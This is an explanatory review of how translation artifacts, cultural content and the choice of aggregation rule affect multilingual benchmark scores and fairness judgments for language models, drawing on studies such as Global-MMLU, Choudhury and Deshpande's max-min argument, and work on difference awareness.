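Translation can distort a score even when every sentence is translated correctly. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models of that period had learned from their English training data to treat many shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first. But the professional translators who worked on XNLI, a test in 15 languages, translated the two sentences separately,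 which can remove shared words. If both English sentences contain "car", one Spanish translation might use "coche" and the other "auto". The multilingual model XLM-R answered "follows" for 32% of the English items and only 27% of the translated ones, although the correct share was a third in both.

The researchers then trained XLM-R on English text that a program had translated into Finnish and back, again one sentence at a time. The average gap between English and the other 14 languages shrank from 10.0 points to 6.8. The new training added no text in those languages, so about a third of the original gap had little to do with how well the model handled them. The new training did not clearly improve results on a test that native speakers wrote directly in Spanish, which supports the explanation. Word overlap is a shortcut, so the English score may have been too high rather than the others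 too low, as Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge.

Translationese may also raise scores. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) compared human and machine translations of the same kind of questions. In French, models generally did better on the human translations. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations, perhaps because models learn languages with little online text largely from machine translations. If so, a machine-translated test overstates how well these models handle Yoruba as people write it.

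Some researchers suspect that translation inflates scores more generally, because a translated question may keep traces of English that help a model trained mostly on English. Lin, Liu and Li looked for this effect in Chinese benchmarks in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) and found no consistent sign of it. When they translated Chinese items back into English, three OpenAI models scored an average of 2.2 points lower than on the original English. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.1 to 4.4 points, and translating twice could have introduced errors. The same three models scored about as well on translated MMLU as on exam questions written in Chinese. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, scored 8 and 13 points lower on the translated questions, though the two tests cover different material.

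Lin and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 119 of the translated items in more natural Chinese. Scores rose by 10.3 points on items where translation had seemed to cause trouble and fell by 1.5 points on items where it had not. But the researchers had put items in the first group because at least one of the three OpenAI models got the Chinese version wrong, and in the second because all three got it right. Scores in the first group had more room to rise, so some of the difference would have appeared even if the rewriting had no effect.

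### Content from another culture

Even a perfect translation of MMLU would still contain questions about American history and law. Singh and colleagues asked annotators to review 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject, and mark as culturally sensitive those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and by majority vote 28% were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. In one MMLU subject, models must judge behaviour by moral standards "in the US", and those questions would still be about American standards after translation into Hindi.

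The researchers then ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on the sensitive questions alone and on the rest. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, the models moved a total of 7.3 places on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the rest, averaged over languages. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the other questions make up 72% of the sample and a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive questions also come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, so a model could rise because it is good at history in general. The rankings depend on the mix of questions, but culture may not be the main reason.

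### Can a translated test replace a local one?

A more direct approach is to test the same models on both a translated benchmark and a native one, meaning one originally written in the language it tests. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) did this with 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They made seven pairings, each of a native benchmark and a DeepL translation of MMLU into the same language.

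| Native test | Language | Rank agreement | Added predictive value | Evidence for added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE exam questions | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Public broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
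| INCLUDE exam questions | Estonian | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | Swedish | 0.51 | 0.035 | None found |

The measure of rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. At a tau of 0.89, the tests agree on about 95% of pairs, and at 0.51, on about 75%.

High agreement alone does not show that a translated test captures what the native one does. The models ranged from under 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to 70 billion or more. Large models beat small ones on almost any test, so two tests with nothing else in common could still produce similar rankings. A model that reads Swedish well will also tend to do better on everything in Swedish. The researchers therefore predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele,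 a reading test that exists in all five languages. Then they added the translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved:

native score = a + b × log(size) + c × Belebele + d × translated MMLU

The added predictive value in the table is the increase in R², the share of the variation between models that the formula explains. For the Swedish exams, translated MMLU explained a further 12.8% of the variation. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading ability had already explained 95.4%, and translated MMLU explained a further 2.4%, about half of what remained. The researchers called the evidence robust only if it was statistically significant and held up both when they resampled the models and when they left out each of 17 model families in turn.

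For the facts about Sweden, they found no significant added value (p = 0.242), but this doesn't show that there is none. The estimate of d was 0.14, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.33. The Swedish test was also the only native test with open-ended questions, while the others were multiple choice like MMLU. A model may have done badly because it didn't know Swedish public figures, or because it had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Separating these explanations would require asking about the same facts in both formats.

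Translated MMLU helped to predict scores even on the Norwegian quiz, which asks about Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs. Within translated MMLU, the culturally sensitive questions and the others ranked the 29 models almost identically, with agreement of 0.91 to 0.94. This suggests that culturally sensitive questions affect rankings less than the Global-MMLU results imply. How well translated MMLU predicts scores on a native test seems to depend more on how much their subject matter overlaps than on how local the native test is, although seven pairings are too few to establish this. The study also used only one translation program and five European languages, and its measure of reading ability, Belebele, is a translated test.

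Benchmark scores can also be compared with people's opinions of the models. A review of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that scores on translated benchmarks correlated with local people's judgments at 0.47, compared with 0.68 for native benchmarks.

### Translated bias tests

An exam question usually keeps its right answer in translation, but a stereotype may not exist in the target society. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) notes that the 1,508 examples in CrowS-Pairs concern groups that have faced disadvantage in the United States. A Hindi translation would test American stereotypes and could miss prejudice based on caste. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023) warns that translated datasets can leave out whole categories of discrimination. Researchers still translate bias benchmarks;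 *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, used DeepL to translate BBQ questions into five languages and compared GPT-4's bias scores.

In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) machine-translated 362 items, mostly from StereoSet and BBQ, into seven languages and scored ten small open models on them. All ten had lower average stereotype scores in each of the seven languages than in English. They preferred the stereotype on 63% of the English items, for example, but on only 51% of the Swahili ones. A reader could easily conclude that the models are almost unbiased in Swahili.

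Kumar also reworded the English items to find out how much scores vary within one language. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than the changes from rewording, so they were probably real. But they did not show that the models were fairer. The models' preferences on individual items were about as strong as in English, but they more often pointed in opposite directions and so cancelled out in the average. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on each of two English items, where 0.5 means no preference, and 0.7 and 0.3 on their translations. The average falls from 0.7 to 0.5, though neither preference is weaker.

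An item's English score also predicted its translated score poorly. The correlation was 0.23, compared with 0.48 between an item's English score and its score after rewording in English. Kumar checked Hindi and Spanish and found that rewording the translated items changed their scores little, so random noise is an unlikely explanation in those two languages. The models may be following other stereotypes or reacting to features of the translated wording. Most of the drop came from StereoSet items, which had serious defects before translation. Some items became unusable because their stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions were identical after translation. This happened in 37 translations, mostly because the target language does not mark gender on the pronoun.

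Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of BBQ, keeps some items, changes the target group in others, removes those that did not fit and adds new ones. Its bias scores differed from those of a machine-translated BBQ, even on the items the two share. One version per language may not be enough. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) covers Bangladesh because an existing Bengali benchmark focuses on India. *MBBQ* (2024) includes only stereotypes that hold in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, which makes comparison fairer but leaves out prejudices specific to one society. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) uses 12,000 Reddit posts in four languages. It translates only the search terms used to find the posts, so the examples are local, but they reflect what Reddit users write about.

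### When is translation good enough?

The best argument for translation is that shared items make comparison possible. If a model scores 80% on Estonian school exams and 70% on a Danish citizenship test, nobody can tell whether its Estonian is better or the Estonian questions were easier. *Multilingual European Language Models* (Barth and Rehm, 2025) points out that native tests are not comparable item for item and bring local content of their own. Writing them also requires people with the right expertise in every language. The Nordic and Baltic results suggest that a cheap translated test often works nearly as well as a native one for ranking models on widely taught subjects.

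Post-editing, in which people correct a machine translation, keeps the same questions in every language and removes many errors. Professional editors changed 38.5% of the Global-MMLU questions they reviewed in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Post-editing doesn't change what the questions are about, so those on US history remain in the benchmark.

Localisation goes further and adapts the task to the target country. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) did this for a test of AI agents, which search the web and use other tools to complete a task. In the machine-translated Arabic version, the expected answer "CUB", Cuba's Olympic country code, had become the word for a lion cub, so a correct answer would have counted as wrong. The Korean version of a task about returning bottles on a road trip still used American highways, so reviewers moved it to Korean roads. After such changes,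 the success rates of three leading models rose by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points. In Hindi, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 29.7% to 62.4%, closing about two thirds of the gap with its English score of 79.4%.

The researchers work for a translation company, which has an interest in this finding, but the broken answers are easy to verify. Their data also suggest that a limited budget should go first to fixing mismatches between question and answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models, the result changed on 68% of the tasks with such a mismatch and on 41% of those with awkward phrasing. Many tasks had several problems at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of each correction. Localisation also weakens the main advantage of translation, because a task about a road trip in Korea is no longer the same item as one about a road trip in America, even though reviewers tried to keep them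 equally difficult.

To keep the same questions in every language without giving English an advantage, Artetxe and colleagues suggested writing them in another language first, then translating them into English and the remaining languages. The English score would then also come from translated text, though the questions would still reflect the culture of the country where they were written.

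## What would count as fair performance across groups?

Even if the tests accurately measure how well a model performs for each group, someone must still decide which pattern of scores is fair. In the table, aⱼ is model A's score for group or language j, bⱼ is model B's, n is the number of groups, and ā is the average of A's scores.

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Every group gets the same score | (1/n) Σ(aⱼ − ā)² = 0 |
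| Highest average | Prefer the model with the best average, counting every group equally | largest (1/n) Σaⱼ |
| Weighted average | Count groups by their number of speakers or their need | largest Σwⱼaⱼ, where Σwⱼ = 1 |
| Pareto dominance | Prefer A to B if it is at least as good for every group and better for one | aⱼ ≥ bⱼ for every j, aⱼ > bⱼ for some j |
| Max-min | Prefer the model whose worst score is highest | largest min(a₁, …, aₙ) |

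These rules can lead to different choices, as four invented models show.

| Model | Language X (80% of speakers) | Language Y (15%) | Language Z (5%) | Average | Weighted by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 60 | 40 | 65 | 87.0 |
| Q | 80 | 78 | 52 | 70 | 78.3 |
| R | 65 | 64 | 60 | 63 | 64.6 |
| S | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |

P has the best weighted average, Q the best plain average and R the best minimum. Only S has equal scores across languages, although R is better than S in every language. Pareto dominance therefore rules out S, but it can't decide between P, Q and R, because each is the best in one language.

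*Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in error across languages, and notes that random output would satisfy it. CoreNLP came close to equal error across groups on lower-case text because it missed nearly every name.

A weighted average also requires a choice of weights. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) proposes a family of averages weighted by demand. If language j has sⱼ speakers, its weight is sⱼ^τ divided by the sum of that quantity over all languages. Setting τ to 1 counts every speaker equally, and setting it to 0 counts every language equally.

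Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, applied the version with τ = 1 to India, where they count 691.6 million speakers of Hindi and 1.6 million of Bodo. Raising Bodo's score from 0 to 100 then adds less to the average than a quarter-point gain in Hindi. They therefore also report the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all languages score the same and approaches 1 when only one language scores above 0. It depends only on relative scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

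### Choosing a rule without saying so

*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) examines how researchers choose between models trained on many languages. In the papers it discusses, researchers declared a model the best if it matched or beat its rivals in every language. If no model did, they usually compared unweighted averages across languages. Choudhury and Deshpande found no formal justification for using unweighted averages, and no paper that used a weighted one. They chose the papers as illustrations and did not sample systematically.

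The choice of rule does not always matter. Unicoder's developers compared their model with two rivals, and it had the highest average score on seven of the nine tasks that Choudhury and Deshpande tabulate, and also the highest minimum on seven. The choice did matter when the same developers tested which single language should supply the labelled training examples. They preferred Spanish, Greek and Turkish, which gave the best averages. The max-min rule would favour Swahili, probably because Swahili usually had the lowest score and training directly on it raised that score.

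Choudhury and Deshpande argue that the average does not suit the purpose of these models, which is largely to serve languages with little labelled data. The average can rise even if a model improves only on languages it already handled well. They do not recommend requiring equal scores either, because languages differ in how much training data they have, and the requirement could produce a worse model overall. Instead, they draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should most benefit the least advantaged.

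Their formal argument for max-min combines four conditions. A model that scores higher in every language must count as better. Neither swapping the languages' names nor rescaling all the scores in a way that preserves their order may change the choice. If two models differ in only two languages, and one model's two scores lie between the other's, the model with the narrower gap must count as better. A theorem from the 1970s shows that a choice meeting these conditions must maximise the lowest score, provided that mixtures of the models are also available.

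The rescaling condition rules out averages because rescaling can change which average is higher. Scores of 90 and 40 have a higher average than 66 and 60, but a lower one after taking square roots. The lower score in each pair stays lower on either scale. The main moral assumption is the condition about narrowing gaps. It ranks scores of 11 and 12 above scores of 10 and 90, even though one language loses 78 points and the other gains only one. Anyone who finds that unreasonable can reject the condition, and without it the theorem no longer leads to max-min.

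There is also an argument for the max-min rule that doesn't rely on Rawls. Suppose a developer wants the best weighted average score across languages but has no idea what the weights should be. A cautious developer would assume the worst weights for each model, which put all the weight on its lowest score, and would therefore choose the model whose lowest score is highest, as the max-min rule requires. But a developer who knows roughly how many people will use each language can rule out such extreme weights, and may then choose a different model.

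### What max-min costs

Choudhury and Deshpande applied the rule to published results for models from 2020. The table compares two of them, XLM-R and MMTE, on three tasks.

| Task | XLM-R average | XLM-R lowest | MMTE average | MMTE lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Question answering (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Named entity recognition | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

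Max-min selects MMTE all three times. This choice is persuasive in part-of-speech tagging, where MMTE raises the lowest score by 27.2 points and lowers the average by only 0.3. It is less persuasive in named entity recognition, where MMTE raises the lowest score by 2.6 points and lowers the average by 7.1. A system that scores 3.9 is about as useless as one that scores 1.3, so speakers of the worst-served language gain almost nothing while others lose a good deal. Another model, mBERT, had an average of 62.2 and a minimum of 3.6. MMTE beats it under max-min by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily come from a few test items.

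Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to examine languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and to decide whether to include each one on practical grounds, such as how reliable the test is in that language. This matters most for max-min, because one faulty test, such as a badly translated one, can produce a very low score that determines the whole result. A low score is a reason to check the test, but dropping a language for its score alone could exclude the very languages the rule is meant to protect.

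They also suggest a compromise for researchers who prefer averages, which is to choose the model with the higher minimum when two averages are sufficiently close. This selects MMTE for part-of-speech tagging and XLM-R for named entity recognition, and both choices seem right. But someone has to decide how close is close enough, which is hard. In question answering, for example, MMTE's minimum is 18 points higher but its average is 7 points lower, and reasonable people could disagree about which model is better.

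### Equality by making people worse off

The usual objection to equal scores is that a developer can achieve them by harming the group that was doing better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients will develop the disease, and the system flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the White ones. Its developers make it flag Black patients more readily, so it catches 70 of the 100 but also raises more false alarms. If catching more would cause too many false alarms, the developers can still close the gap by making the system miss ten more White patients, which doesn't help any Black patients.

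Fairness methods can make results worse for one group without any developer intending it. They typically search for the most accurate model whose scores are nearly equal across groups. Changing the predictions a model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases, so the way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is often to raise one group's score and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with a slightly more flexible model. All three fairness settings they tried improved the result for the disadvantaged group and worsened it for the advantaged one. A report that gives only the remaining gap would not show that the advantaged group's result got worse.

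Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that help nobody. Some losses do help another group. If an employer has ten vacancies, hiring more people from one group means hiring fewer from another. Training one model on many languages slightly reduces its performance in those with the most data, but improves it in some of the others. Mittelstadt and colleagues still consider equality measures useful for finding problems, though not for choosing which model to deploy.

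Max-min neither rewards nor penalizes lowering the better score. It ranks scores of 40 and 90 equal to scores of 40 and 60, because the minimum is the same. Choudhury and Deshpande's more general version, lex-min, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on, so it ranks 40 and 90 higher. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, which are levels of performance that a system must reach for every group. If the minimum for named entity recognition were, say, 30, both XLM-R and MMTE would fail, which is more informative to a developer than ranking a lowest score of 3.9 above one of 1.3.

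### Who is inside a language?

Rules that compare languages treat each language as the thing that deserves fairness, although it is people who use the software. Choudhury and Deshpande acknowledge this, writing that a predictive keyboard or speech recognition may help speakers of some languages far more than a part-of-speech tagger would, and that only usefulness to users can show a system's true value. They compare languages because existing benchmarks measure accuracy on linguistic tasks. *Systematic Inequalities* likewise warns that the relation between measured performance and real usefulness may be complex. Going from 40% to 50% may make no practical difference if people can't rely on the tool at either level, while going from 85% to 95% may make it usable.

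A model's average score for a language can also hide gaps between groups of its speakers. In *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) built a dataset, MozArt, from 100 sentences available in English, Spanish, German and French. They removed one word from each sentence and asked 60 people per language to fill the gap, with equal numbers of native and non-native speakers and of men and women. They checked how often a model's first guess was among a group's answers. The table shows the percentages for XLM-R.

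| Group | English | Spanish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native men | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| Native women | 16.0 | 15.3 | 24.0 | 17.3 |
| Non-native men | 15.3 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 11.4 |
| Non-native women | 20.0 | 14.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Average | 17.0 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

German has the highest average score but also the widest gap between groups, which is between native and non-native women. Spanish has the lowest average, so applying max-min across languages would prioritize it. But the Spanish groups have the most similar scores, and the lowest-scoring group is non-native men in French.

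The dataset is small, with 15 people per group in each language, and the models are old. It is also unclear whether the German gap is unfair, because the score measures whether a model chooses the same words as a group, and a learner of German may not want software that writes like other learners. But the result shows that anyone applying a fairness rule must first choose which groups to compare, and that this choice may change the answer.

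### When should a model treat groups differently?

Most bias tests treat any difference in a model's answers about two groups as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a good model must sometimes distinguish between groups. For example, US law requires men but not women to register for a military draft, and a model that says otherwise is wrong.

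They divide benchmarks into three kinds. Descriptive benchmarks test factual knowledge, so answers are right or wrong. Normative benchmarks test judgments about what someone should do, so the scoring depends on values that the designers ought to state, much as Blodgett and colleagues had demanded. Correlation benchmarks measure associations, such as which jobs a model gives to "the woman" and "the man" when completing a sentence, without specifying whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Of 37 earlier benchmarks, 32 favoured models that ignore group differences. Only three both made clear whether they were testing facts or values and required a model to recognise such differences.

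Wang and colleagues built four descriptive and four normative tests, and no correlation tests.

| Test | Kind | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has a larger share of a religion |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in a US occupation |
| Law | Descriptive | When US law allows different treatment |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has a better claim to asylum |
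| Assumptions | Normative | Which assumption about a person is more harmful |
| Phrases | Normative | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Whether a group needs more help to enter an occupation |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid a costume or get a paid role |

Each test has 2,000 questions, for a total of 16,000, though many are rewordings of the same scenario. In half of the questions, the right answer picks out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups alike. If a model picks the right group H times in the first half and wrongly picks a group F times in the second, its difference awareness is H/1,000 and its contextual awareness is H/(H + F). A model that picked the right group on every question in the first half, but also picked a group on every question in the second, would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5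 on contextual awareness. Random guessing would score a third on both measures.

They tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on older fairness benchmarks, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. Given these instructions, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to neither sex.

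The descriptive results are the stronger evidence, because the answers can be checked against census figures and laws. On the affirmative action test, a model that opposes such programmes in every case gets every difference question wrong, so a low score may reflect moral disagreement. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject their values, and advise users to choose the tests that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

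### Do models lack the ability, or take a shortcut?

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the low scores. They suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to treating everyone equally because that is easier than working out what the differences imply. To test this, they split the task into two steps. They first give the model a summary of Rawls's principles and ask whether group membership matters in the scenario, then ask it to answer the question.

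They tried this on the four normative tests with ten models, ranging from 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Luna. The two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even though one rival method included worked examples from the test itself. The table averages their published results over the ten models.

| Test | Difference awareness, direct answer | Difference awareness, two steps | Accuracy on all questions, direct answer | Accuracy on all questions, two steps |
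|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

On the first two tests, the models improved overall. On affirmative action, they did much better where groups needed different treatment but no better overall, because their accuracy where equal treatment was right fell from about 53% to about 25%. In the first step, eight of the ten models answered that group membership mattered in more than 96% of the affirmative action scenarios, when it mattered in only half. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models had largely replaced one shortcut with another.

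The researchers also replaced the models' first-step answers with correct or deliberately wrong ones. Average accuracy on affirmative action was 77% with the correct answers and 38% with the wrong ones, but on assumptions it was 41% and 39%. If models improved because they first determined whether a difference mattered, wrong first answers should have lowered accuracy on both tests. The shortcut explanation is therefore plausible for some of the low scores, but the two-step method doesn't show that models can identify when to distinguish between groups.

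### Can a general-purpose model be fair at all?

Research on fairness in machine learning has developed stricter criteria for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. Demographic parity requires a system to approve the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires each group to have the same approval rate among qualified people and the same approval rate among unqualified people. Equal precision requires the same share of approved people in each group to be qualified.

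These criteria conflict when the share of people who qualify differs between groups. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 20 of 100 in group B. A bank's system approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. It approves 40 good applicants and 10 bad ones in group A, and 16 good and 16 bad in group B. It therefore approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B, and its precision is 80% for A and 50% for B.

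*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that a general-purpose language model can't reliably satisfy even one such criterion across all its uses. Unlike a lending system, a chatbot has no known population or defined decision. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the usual metrics need class labels and a count of how many people from each group have each label, which free text does not provide. Requirements also conflict between uses. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, while a doctor may need it to take sex or pregnancy into account. Developers can't solve the problem by combining fair components, because two systems that are each fair can produce unfair results together.

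The title is stronger than the argument, which is not a mathematical proof. Anthis and colleagues also leave open how closely a model could meet these criteria in practice. They argue against a general guarantee of fairness and recommend testing models in specific uses, with developers sharing data on what people ask. For example, a hospital that uses a language model to decide which patients to see first knows who its patients are and can later find out who was seriously ill. It can compare the model's error rates between groups, even if nobody can do the same for everything else the model does.
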